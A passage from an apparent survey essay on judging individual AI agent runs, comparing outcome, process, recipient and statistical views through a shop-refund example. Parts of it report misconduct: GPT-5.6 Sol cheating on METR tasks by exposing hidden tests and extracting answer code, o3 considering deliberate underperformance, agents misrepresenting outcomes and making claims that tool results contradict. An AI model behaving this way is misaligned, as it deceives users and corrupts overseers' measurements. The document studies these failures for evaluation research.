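A safer approach is to limit process checks to rules that applied before the run began. A rule such as "Ask for confirmation before refunding" lets the agent choose how to do everything else, so an unexpected route still passes if it includes the confirmation. However, such checks cover only what someone wrote down. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses unwritten professional norms and treats every violation as equally serious, so a small misstatement about the policy fails a run just as a forbidden payment does.

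Kirgis and colleagues also consider the objection that long logs are expensive to read and that the readers need checking too. They reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished log is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that performs poorly as an agent may still read logs competently.

### Whether stated reasoning explains the action

Many traces include the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but this text may not explain the action. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) reviews earlier research and cautions against taking such text as a faithful record of how a model reached its output. If the reasoning is partly a justification for a decision the model would have made anyway, a run may look careful without having been careful.

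*Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a test in which researchers forced an agent to accept, as the first step of its reasoning, that humans do not cause climate change. Its final answer was nearly identical to its earlier one, which suggests that the answer did not depend on the written premises. But the model had probably learned the usual answer in training. An agent that has to find out whether a particular order qualifies for a refund has no learned answer to rely on.

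Other experiments found that the written reasoning does influence what agents do. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) took the prompt from one decision and inserted most of the reasoning from another, in which the agent had chosen a different action. The model's preferred action then matched the inserted reasoning in 68.9 per cent of 396 pairs, so the text often steered the action, but not always. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a similar dependence in two small Qwen models that had to work out which file they were allowed to move.

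A mismatch can also arise earlier, between the reasoning and the decision. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents in a social simulation generally carried out their stated decisions, but that the decisions often did not follow from their preceding reasoning. Such mismatches are difficult to measure. The apparent rate of mismatch between stated and actual decisions varied about tenfold, depending on whether the researchers inferred the decision from free text or had the agent mark it explicitly.

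Defenders of the view can accept all this, because most process checks don't use the agent's reasoning. If the trace is complete, its tool calls and messages show whether the agent opened a record or asked for confirmation. In Kirgis and colleagues' terms, a log is better evidence of how an agent acted than of why.

Sometimes, however, the reasoning is the only evidence of a problem. Kirgis and colleagues describe a test in which OpenAI's model o3 considered underperforming on purpose but then answered honestly. Its actions alone would have raised no suspicion. Reasoning like this is a good reason to examine the model's other runs, but it is weak evidence that this run failed, since the model did not act on the idea.

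### The refund run judged by its course

The refund run failed if it is judged by its course. The shop's rules require a confirmation before a refund, and the trace shows that the agent skipped it. The multiplication rule that Cao and colleagues use therefore reduces the result to zero, even though the database shows the correct refund of 80 euros. The two minutes missing from the payment provider's log do not change this verdict, because they could not contain a confirmation that the agent never requested. They would matter if the agent had followed every rule, since the shop would still have to establish that the money had moved.

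Opening the other customer's record was less clearly a violation. If the shop forbids agents to open records unrelated to the request, it was a second breach, whether or not the agent changed or disclosed anything. Without such a rule, a grader can say only that the step was unnecessary.

Averaging the scores for each step could give a different verdict. Suppose the run had ten turns, and the grader gave 0.9 to eight of them and 0 to the two in which the agent opened the record and skipped the confirmation. The process score would be 0.72, above ClawTrack's threshold of 0.60. ClawTrack also has a safety check that sets the task score to zero for severe violations, so the verdict would depend on whether the grader considered either breach severe. For rules that an agent must never break, a separate check is therefore safer than an average.

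The customer may nevertheless have her money, so the shop should record the refund separately from the rules the agent broke. If the shop records only "failed", someone could run the task again.

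## The view that the person who asked for the work decides

On the view that the person who asked for the work decides, a run succeeds if that person accepts the result, or would accept it if they examined it properly and were competent to judge it. A run can therefore fail even if the result passes every test and the agent broke no rules, because the person may still not want the result.

### What a request leaves out

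One argument for this view is that nobody writes down everything they want. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks such as comparing products and planning trips, gives the example of a user moving from Florida to Minnesota. She needs advice on preparing for cold weather, whether or not she asks for it. For each of the 77 tasks, at least three people worked out what the user would reasonably expect and turned it into criteria, 7.6 per task on average.

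Recipients think of some requirements only when they see the work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) describes how the programming agent Devin changed a file that the project's maintainer wanted left alone. The maintainer told it, "Don't edit this file at all", and had to repeat this when the next version still contained some of the changes. OpenAI similarly attributes the mismatches between descriptions and tests in SWE-bench Pro to people writing the descriptions for colleagues they could discuss the details with.

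Someone who prefers outcome checks can keep adding conditions, but each one is a guess about what the recipient wants. If the check's result differs from the recipient's judgment, it seems odd to trust the guess over the person whose wishes it was meant to predict.

A recipient can also tell which omissions matter. In *ARE-bench* (2026), which uses tasks from researchers' working sessions, the best model met every requirement in about 66.2 per cent of runs. Of that model's 76 failed runs, 47 missed only one or two items on the checklist. The researcher who asked for the work knows whether a missing item was the main thing she needed or something she can quickly add.

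### The user, the expert and the organisation

More than one party may have a claim to be the recipient. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a contract and accepts the summary as clear and useful. A lawyer does not accept it because it leaves out a clause on liability, and the company rejects the run because the agent sent the contract to an outside service.

Studies with simulated users show how far a user's judgement can differ from a task's official result. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), one user wanted a simple dinner from a shop's buy-one-get-one offers. The agent suggested pork chops or steak with bacon or sausage, which met three of the four criteria, but the user rated the result 2 out of 5. Other users thought a failed task was complete, sometimes because the agent had misrepresented the outcome. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) examined 4,594 conversations that had passed the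 task's own check and found that 43.8 per cent left at least one of the user's needs partly or wholly unmet. In its finance tasks, an agent that gave in to a user's objection could leave out part of what an expert's answer contained. Real users may behave differently, so these studies are better evidence that the judgements can differ than of how often they do.

Salesforce's *Why Technical Accuracy is the Wrong Metric for Agent Success* reports that, in the company's own analysis of transcripts, nearly one in seven interactions that looked successful in the logs had failed the user, for example because the agent was too slow, too wordy or too hard to verify. The figure deserves little weight because Salesforce sells AI agents to businesses and the article gives neither the number of transcripts nor the method of judging them.

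An organisation can refuse work for reasons unrelated to its quality. In open-source programming, an agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge or reject. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 353 rejected pull requests from agents. Only 35.7 per cent showed a clear failure by the agent. Another 31.2 per cent were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicating another change or being replaced by a newer one. The remaining 33.1 per cent had no visible reason. A refusal is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the agent's work until someone establishes who refused it and why.

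### Maintainers and patches that had passed the tests

*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR asked four maintainers from the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects to review 296 patches by agents built on five models. The SWE-bench Verified benchmark had already tested the patches, and 265 had passed. The maintainers said whether they would accept each patch or request changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

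The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only about 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a model with a 34 per cent acceptance rate would score 50. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the agents' test-passing patches would not have been merged. The models' average score was 24.2 percentage points lower under the maintainers' review than under the tests.

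Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the reported fault or because they broke other code. Those runs also failed on the final-state view, even though they passed the tests. Other patches worked but were badly written or didn't follow the project's standards. A defender of outcome checks would count these runs as successes, but the maintainers, who would have to look after the code for years, would not.

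The study probably makes the agents look worse than they would in ordinary use, because they had one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, no chance to respond to comments. However, METR also made the test easier by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the proportions may well be different for current models, although the distinction between code that works and code that a project will accept doesn't depend on the model.

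### Two research papers that the experts rejected

A research task may have no test to pass. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The questions were how far the personas of language models can be controlled, and how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a model for analysing tables. The agent worked on each question for six days, with 3,000 dollars of model usage and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

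The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers read the logs and found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results. A check for only a finished paper with reproducible results would have passed both runs, but the experts gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a "reject" and a "strong reject".

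They objected mainly to the reasoning. Both agents began with sensible ideas, much like the authors' own, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both reviewers also found the writing so dense that they struggled to tell what the agent had done.

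The reviewers may have been stricter than a stranger would be, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. But AI reviewers that the agents consulted during the work raised many of the same criticisms, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have ruled them out before review. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol in its own scaffold, Codex, and saw many of the same faults. The study covered only two research questions, so it can't establish how often agents fail at research, but the experts' reasons are specific enough for others to check.

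### Evidence that arrives after acceptance

A recipient may accept work today and find a fault in it next month, so a verdict based on acceptance needs a date. Huang and colleagues scored the same finished outputs three times to measure how quickly a judgement can change. The average score fell from 68.98 per cent to 63.01 per cent after 20 days and 61.42 per cent after 30, as the web pages cited in the outputs changed.

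Not all later events count against the original work. If an agent recommends a bag for under 75 dollars and the shop raises the price a week later, the recommendation was right when the user received it. But if a program fails a month after delivery because of a bug that was there from the start, the recipient was wrong to accept it.

Programming projects keep records that researchers can search for such mistakes. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 4,505 merged pull requests from agents for 30 days each. A later fix touched the same files in 22.9 per cent of cases, but repaired the agent's specific change in only 4.5 per cent. Half of the fixes came within the first week. In the same projects, the odds of such a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (95 per cent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

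A project can also revert a change, removing it altogether. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, reports that projects reverted 6.1 per cent of changes by OpenAI's Codex, 14.5 per cent of Devin's and 11.5 per cent of those by people within 90 days. These counts are rough because they rely on messages attached to later changes in the most heavily edited file, which may refer to a different change. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) matched each revert to a particular pull request and found that only 17 of 5,878 were reverted within 30 days, or 0.3 per cent, although it couldn't tell how many of those changes an agent had written. The shorter period explains some of the gap, but the counting method probably matters too.

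How long code lasts is an even less certain sign of quality. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) found that agents' code received more corrective maintenance than people's across 182 projects. But such comparisons depend heavily on the analysis. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) report that 15 of 22 analyses showed projects modifying Devin's code sooner than human code when every line was treated as independent, but only 3 did after allowing for the tendency of lines in one project to change together.

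A revert is a reason to investigate a single run, but the project may just have changed its plans. If the maintainers accepted a change on 3 May and removed it in June, it is still true that they accepted it, but it may not be true that the change was sound. Knowing about a bad outcome can also make a reviewer who reopens the question in June too harsh.

### Disagreement, unchecked work and hidden effects

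Opponents of this view point out that competent recipients disagree. Maintainers recruited by METR turned down about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two committees, and according to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If success depends on who happens to review the work, then success looks more like luck than a property of the run.

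On average, the maintainers judged the human patches to be about 90 per cent of the way to something they would merge, so they seem to have disagreed mostly over finishing touches. Defenders of the view can add that the same work can satisfy one client and fail another, since the two may want different things. That reply is weaker when the same client would give different answers on different days. Writing down the criteria beforehand, as Huang and colleagues did, reduces this problem but brings back the incomplete descriptions that the view was supposed to avoid.

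People also accept work they haven't checked. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite earlier research in which 61.4 per cent of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. Among 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues inspected, 79.1 per cent showed no feedback or correction from a reviewer. Some reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say, but their pull requests look the same in the record as those nobody read. In another 15.4 per cent, reviewers asked for revisions or corrected the code themselves, so the agent didn't produce the accepted version alone.

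Defenders of the view usually answer that careless acceptance doesn't count, because the standard is what a competent recipient would accept after checking. This meets the objection, but the verdict may then rest on a judgement that nobody has made. The recipient's next action can provide some evidence. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026), users repeated their request after 51.5 per cent of the turns that the study classed as failures, compared with 12.6 per cent of successes. A user who asks again has probably not accepted the first answer, even if she never complains.

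Hidden effects are harder for this view to handle. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), which tests agents that handle phone calls, reports 14 failures in which an agent made a claim with no supporting tool evidence and four in which the claim contradicted a tool's result. The caller hears only a fluent confirmation. Someone could show her the trace before she decides, but she may not understand it, and it may contain other people's data that she has no right to see. The organisation is better placed to judge those parts of the run, so this view works best if the user's acceptance covers only what she can assess.

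### The refund run judged by its recipients

The customer asked for the refund, so her judgement comes first. She will presumably be satisfied if 80 euros reach her account once. Her verdict remains open until she sees the payment. If it appeared on her bank statement, the two minutes missing from the payment provider's log would not matter to her. A payments expert would probably also withhold approval until the bank or the provider confirmed the transfer.

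The shop is a recipient too, because it put the agent to work under its own rules. It already has grounds to refuse the run, since the agent skipped a required confirmation and opened someone else's record, which the customer had no reason to know about. A manager could decide afterwards that the missing confirmation did no harm, but the customer's satisfaction would not excuse opening the record. If the money arrives, the accurate verdict is that the customer accepted the refund and the shop rejected the way its agent handled it.

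## The view that one run is evidence only about a rate

An agent that handles the same refund request twice may ask for confirmation the first time and skip it the second. The view that one run is evidence only about a rate holds that an agent has some probability of succeeding at tasks of a given kind, and that each run is like one toss of a weighted coin, so a good result may be luck. People want to know what they can rely on the agent to do, and they can learn this only by running it repeatedly.

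This matters most when nobody checks the agent's work before it takes effect. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent which succeeds at 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works alone. A shop that has seen only one successful refund can't tell whether its agent never fails, fails at 10 per cent of tasks, or usually fails.

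One success in one run excludes only true success rates below 5 per cent, by the usual statistical standard (a one-sided 95 per cent bound). An agent with a 5 per cent rate would still succeed once in twenty attempts on average. Five successes in five runs exclude rates below 55 per cent, and twenty in twenty exclude rates below 86 per cent. To show that an agent succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time, a tester needs 29 successes without a failure, and to show at least 99 per cent, 299.

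### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers use two measures of repeated runs. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent runs of the same task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has a 43 per cent chance of succeeding in all of eight runs (its pass^8, or 0.9^8) and an almost exactly 100 per cent chance of succeeding in at least one of them (its pass@8).

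pass@k is the better measure when failures cost little and someone can recognise a success. A programmer with a good test suite can ask for eight repairs and keep the one that works. A shop can't issue eight refunds and keep the correct one, and for customer service *τ-bench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, proposed pass^k.

Testers don't know p exactly, so they estimate these measures from the runs they have. If c of n runs succeeded, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the share of sets of k runs that contain only successes. For example, ten runs contain 120 different sets of three. If eight runs succeeded, 56 of those sets contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 46.7 per cent. Cubing the observed rate of 80 per cent gives 51.2 per cent. This method overestimates pass^3 on average because it in effect lets the same successful run count more than once.

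### How much agents vary between runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but setting it to zero doesn't remove all variation, because rounding in the computation can differ slightly depending on how busy the server is. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) investigates two other sources of variation, ambiguous instructions and agents that choose a different plan each time.

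Rabanser and colleagues ran agents built on 15 models five times on each task, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that earlier researchers had checked for errors. They measured outcome consistency by calculating (2p̂ − 1)² for each task, where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded, and averaging over tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. Because an agent that always fails gets a perfect score, the measure is useful only alongside a success rate.

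Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model can attempt a task in more ways. Rabanser and colleagues also combined consistency with how well the agents coped with disturbances and how accurately they predicted their own success. This combined measure improved only slightly across 24 months of model releases, although accuracy rose steadily. They tested only one scaffold on each benchmark, and the newest models in the study date from spring 2026.

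More recent models still vary from run to run. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, and ran each task 20 times. Each run started from a fresh copy of the data and ended with an outcome check of the database. The best agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 66.5 per cent of runs but passed all 20 runs on only 47.5 per cent of the tasks.

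Deployed agents also vary from run to run. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied a deployed agent that answers questions about software products by searching the documentation. They asked it 739 questions ten times each. The agent found the page containing the answer in 61.5 per cent of runs. It found the page at least once for 69.4 per cent of the questions, and in all ten runs for 50.9 per cent. A language model compared the answers in pairs and judged that 8,092 pairs, about a quarter of all possible pairs, differed in content. The two runs in such a pair most often first diverged in how many searches the agent launched at the start. But finding the page doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and the agent could sometimes answer correctly from a different page.

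Even the average score over a whole benchmark varies from one attempt to the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. A reported two-point improvement based on single runs may therefore be due entirely to chance.

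### Equal averages with different patterns

An agent that averages 50 per cent might always succeed at half its tasks and never at the others, which gives a pass^8 of 50 per cent. It might instead succeed half the time at every task, which gives a pass^8 of 0.4 per cent. The difference is important when judging one run, because an agent of the first kind that succeeds at a task once will succeed at it every time, while one of the second kind still has a 50 per cent chance on its next attempt.

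Real agents fall between these extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early τ-bench result in which GPT-4o succeeded at 61 per cent of retail tasks in a single run and at 25 per cent in all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been about 2 per cent, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. The documentation agent's reliability also varied by question. It found the right page either every time or never for 81.5 per cent of the questions, and only sometimes for the rest.

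In Li and colleagues' results, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and one built on Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, have almost the same average but very different patterns.

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 | Tasks never passed | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 | 408 |

About 78 per cent of the GPT-6 Astra agent's successful runs were on tasks that it passed every time, compared with about 23 per cent for the Kimi-K3 agent. A single success is therefore fairly good evidence that the GPT-6 Astra agent can repeat that task, but much weaker evidence in the case of the Kimi-K3 agent. This counts against the strongest version of the view, that one run never provides much evidence, although it took 20 runs per task to discover this difference between the agents.

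An agent's average success rate can also rise while it gets worse at particular tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compared a Qwen model's results on 104 banking tasks before and after additional training on tasks of this kind. The average rose from 47.9 to 62.4 per cent, but the observed rate fell on 28 of the tasks. Some of those falls were probably due to chance, since fewer than half of all the changes, up or down, were statistically distinguishable from zero.

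The spread between tasks also limits what a tester can learn by repeating them. Milletarì and Kundu show that if a tester runs M randomly chosen tasks N times each, the variance of the average success rate is

(τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)] / N) / M

Here ρ is the agent's true success rate on a task, τ² is the variance of those rates between tasks, and E means the average over tasks. Increasing N shrinks only the second term. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5. A shop that tests its agent 20 times on each of 20 orders learns much more about how the agent handles those orders than about how it will handle the next one. If the 20 orders are all unusually simple, repeating them more times will not correct the estimate.

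### The reference class problem

To judge one run by a success rate, someone has to decide which other runs to group it with. The refund run belongs to several groups: runs by this agent, retail tasks, refunds, refunds of less than 100 euros, and runs in which the agent opened a stranger's record. Each group may have a different success rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem and usually cite Hans Reichenbach's work on it.

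The choice of which tasks to count can greatly change the success rate. In Li and colleagues' tests, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at 32.1 per cent of all tasks, but at 68.6 per cent of retail tasks and 8.3 per cent of car insurance tasks. Agents also differ in which tasks they do less reliably. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage data analysis, an agent built on GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on tasks in a group labelled "stop" and steadier on those labelled "go", while one built on Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse.

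Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible, but it doesn't always select one class. A shop might have good figures for small refunds and for runs in which the agent opened an unrelated record, but none for runs in both groups. Narrowing the class also leaves fewer runs from which to estimate the rate. The narrowest class contains only the run in question, so its success rate is either 0 or 100 per cent, and the shop is trying to find out which.

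Treating a probability as a degree of belief about this particular run, instead of a frequency in a group, doesn't avoid the problem if Hájek is right. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, he argues that the other main interpretations of probability, including the subjective one, face versions of it. Devanesan (2023) makes a similar point about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. A doctor who says that a probability expresses her belief about one patient still has to decide which facts about the patient should determine it.

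*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can efficiently reduce the problem when someone makes predictions about many cases at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. A company that reviews a million refunds can therefore make its estimates accurate across many overlapping groups of runs, but for one customer's refund it still has to choose which group's rate to apply.

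### How a rate changes the verdict on one run

The customer might object that her refund either arrived or did not, whatever happens in other runs. Defenders of the view can agree and reply that anyone judging her run still needs a rate, because checks make mistakes, and how far to trust a check depends partly on how often runs of that kind succeed.

Suppose an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and a check passes 95 per cent of successes and 20 per cent of failures. In 1,000 runs, about 900 will succeed, and the check will pass 855 of them and reject 45. It will also pass 20 of the 100 failures and reject the other 80. Of the 875 runs that pass, 855 succeeded, so a run that passes has a 97.7 per cent probability of having succeeded. Of the 125 runs that the check rejects, 45 succeeded, so even a rejected run has a 36 per cent probability of having succeeded.

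If the agent succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, the same check passes 285 successes and 140 failures, so a run that passes has only a 67 per cent probability of having succeeded.

Bayes' rule gives these results. The odds of success after the check equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times likelier the check's result is if the run succeeded than if it failed. For a pass, this factor is 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75, so odds of 9 to 1 become 42.75 to 1, which is the 97.7 per cent probability of success. For a fail, the factor is 0.05 / 0.80, so the odds fall to one sixteenth of their earlier value.

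The result of the calculation also depends on the choice of reference class. If the Claude Opus 4.6 agent passes this check on a retail task, the probability that it succeeded is 91 per cent if the shop starts from the agent's retail rate, but 69 per cent if it starts from the rate for all tasks. The formula uses the share of true successes that the check fails, which is easy to confuse with the share of recorded failures that were really successes. Dong and colleagues' figure of 10.7 per cent is the latter. Like the 36 per cent above, it is a result of the calculation, and it would change if the agents succeeded more or less often.

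Under this approach, two runs with identical traces and final states can get different verdicts because one of the agents has a worse record. This is correct as an estimate of what happened, though it would be an unfair reason to punish or reward an agent's maker. The agent's record matters much less when the evidence about the run is strong. Suppose the shop can ask the payment provider directly, and the provider confirms 95 per cent of completed refunds and only 0.1 per cent of those that never happened. After a confirmation, the probability of success is 99.8 per cent for the agent that succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and more than 99.9 per cent for the one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

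### How verdicts on single runs change a rate

A rate is calculated from verdicts on individual runs, so it can be no better than those verdicts. In the example above, the check passes 87.5 per cent of the runs of an agent whose true success rate is 90 per cent. If the check passed half of all failures instead of a fifth, the same 87.5 per cent would imply a true rate of 83 per cent. More runs would make the 87.5 per cent more precise but would not show whether the true rate was 90 or 83 per cent.

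The problem is greater when people disagree about what counts as success. METR (2026) ran into this in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people need to complete it, and reports an agent's time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It counted a run as cheating if the agent improved its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy the task did not allow. In some runs, the agent's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would later have to pass. In another task, the agent extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

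METR calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The first is METR's standard method. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and it regards its tasks as unreliable for measuring horizons anywhere near 270 hours.

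The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest. Repeating the tasks would narrow the intervals but could not show which method is right, because the methods differ on whether a run that reached its score by a forbidden route succeeded. The views based on the final state, the course of the run or the recipient each provide an answer, and the statistical view needs one of those answers before it can be used to count successes.

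### The refund run as one observation

On this view, the refund run is a single observation, and the shop should be slow to draw conclusions from it. Counting the run as a success rules out only success rates below 5 per cent, and counting it as a failure because of the skipped confirmation rules out only rates above 95 per cent.

To learn more, the shop can copy its database, simulate the payment provider and give the agent many different refund requests, several times each. It should count wrong payments, skipped confirmations and opened records separately, because an agent can be reliable in one respect and unreliable in another. Payments deserve particular attention because incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models in Rabanser and colleagues' τ-bench runs, according to the language model that judged them. If the agent skips the confirmation in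 12 of 20 trials, it has a habit that the shop needs to correct. If it skips none in 20 trials, the true rate is probably below 14 per cent, and the original lapse may have been rare.

These trials can't change the fact that the agent skipped the confirmation in the original run, or show whether the customer received her 80 euros. The shop could look instead at its past refunds. If the provider had paid 999 out of every 1,000 refunds recorded in the shop's database, the shop could reasonably expect that this one had arrived too. But whatever caused the gap in the provider's log may also have interrupted payments. The relevant comparison may therefore be with refunds recorded during such gaps, for which the shop probably has no figures.

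## The view that a verdict may claim only what the evidence establishes

A grader that can answer only "pass" or "fail" has to guess when the evidence fits both. On the view that a verdict may claim only what the evidence establishes, a grader should answer "undetermined" in that case. Whoever sets the task still defines success by choosing requirements for the final state, the steps taken or both. The view limits only what a grader may conclude about whether the run met them.

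Supporters of this view argue that people often keep too little of a run to decide whether it succeeded, and that a forced verdict hides this. Gao illustrates the problem with 192 retail runs, 187 of which had carried out the requested return. Gao copied the records, removed the fields that showed the outcome, and ran the checks again. The ordinary checker failed all 192 copies, so 187 of its verdicts were false fails. A second version, supplied with a note about the missing fields, answered "unknown" every time. Both results follow directly from how the two versions handle missing fields, so they don't show how often real graders make this mistake.

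Passing runs can lack evidence too. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined the saved files of five agent configurations on 108 benchmark tasks. Every model had some passing runs with no traceable computation behind the answer, and the rate differed tenfold between models. Those answers may be correct, but the files don't show how the agents reached them.

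Verdicts can also depend on which files are kept. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, one of the two language-model reviewers changed 12 of its verdicts when it didn't have the screenshots, and the other changed 13.

### A verdict with three values

Gao's definition covers any task with a list of requirements. The verdict is

- pass, if the evidence establishes that the run met every requirement
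- fail, if the evidence establishes that the run violated at least one requirement
- undetermined, in every other case.

Under this view, a pass needs evidence that the agent met every requirement, while a fail needs proof of only one violation. Suppose an agent must send a customer the right invoice and then archive the order. If the mail server's records show that the agent sent the right invoice but nobody can read the archive, the verdict is undetermined. If the records show that it sent the wrong invoice, the run failed, even if nobody can read the archive.

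The definition depends on what it means to establish something. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, a system for checking claims about agents, give a precise condition. Let τ be a complete run, c(τ) the truth of some claim about it, and φ(τ) the evidence that people keep from it. The evidence is sufficient for the claim if, for all possible runs τ₁ and τ₂,

φ(τ₁) = φ(τ₂) ⇒ c(τ₁) = c(τ₂)

Evidence can establish whether a claim is true only if the claim is never true of one run and false of another that leaves the same evidence. Otherwise, even a perfect reader could not always tell from the evidence whether the claim is true.

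This condition applies to a kind of record, but a particular record may settle more than others of its kind. A payment log with a two-minute gap usually can't show that money moved exactly once. But if the log shows two payments outside the gap, it establishes that the money moved more than once.

*When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?* (2026), which concerns runs that span several devices, allows the absence of an event to establish a failure only if the observation interval is complete. It also treats a pending payment as neither a success nor necessarily a failure, since the payment may still go through.

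### Bounds on a success rate

Undetermined runs make a success rate uncertain, but they also show how uncertain it is. Suppose that, of N runs, n₊ passed and n? were undetermined. If every undetermined run really did either succeed or fail, the number of successes lies between n₊ and n₊ + n?. Provided the definite verdicts are correct,

n₊ / N ≤ success rate ≤ (n₊ + n?) / N

For example, if 13 of 20 refund runs passed, 2 failed and 5 were undetermined, the agent's success rate was between 65 and 90 per cent. Leaving out the undetermined runs would give 13 out of 15, or 86.7 per cent. That figure is right only if the undetermined runs succeeded as often as the others.

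These bounds describe only the 20 runs and, unlike a confidence interval, do not estimate how the agent will do in future. More runs with equally poor records would not narrow them, because the gap between the bounds is the share of undetermined runs.

Gao tried this on the 192 retail runs by hiding the order's status in 96 randomly chosen records. The remaining evidence established 92 successes and 4 failures, so the bounds on the success rate were 47.9 and 97.9 per cent. The true rate was 97.4 per cent. Leaving out the undetermined runs would have given 95.8 per cent, which is close because the records were hidden at random. If a crash both interrupted payments and destroyed logs, the undetermined runs would probably include a higher share of failures than the rest.

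*Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, by Shanshan Gao and Liyi Zhou, adds such bounds to five existing benchmarks. The researchers used checklists of what each benchmark's own claim of success required, and examined whether the stored files supported the claim, contradicted it or left it undecided. They did not change the tasks, agents or original graders.

| Benchmark | Tasks examined | Reported success | Bounds from the evidence | Undetermined |
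|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 41 | 61.0% | 15.9% to 65.9% | 50.0% |
| AgentDojo (usefulness and security) | 100 | 80.7% | 63.7% to 80.3% | 16.7% |
| tau3-retail (customer service) | 100 | 77.0% | 70.7% to 71.0% | 0.3% |
| MiniWoB (small web tasks) | 100 | 40.0% | 39.3% to 39.3% | 0.0% |
| AppWorld (linked applications) | 100 | 73.3% | 73.3% to 73.3% | 0.0% |

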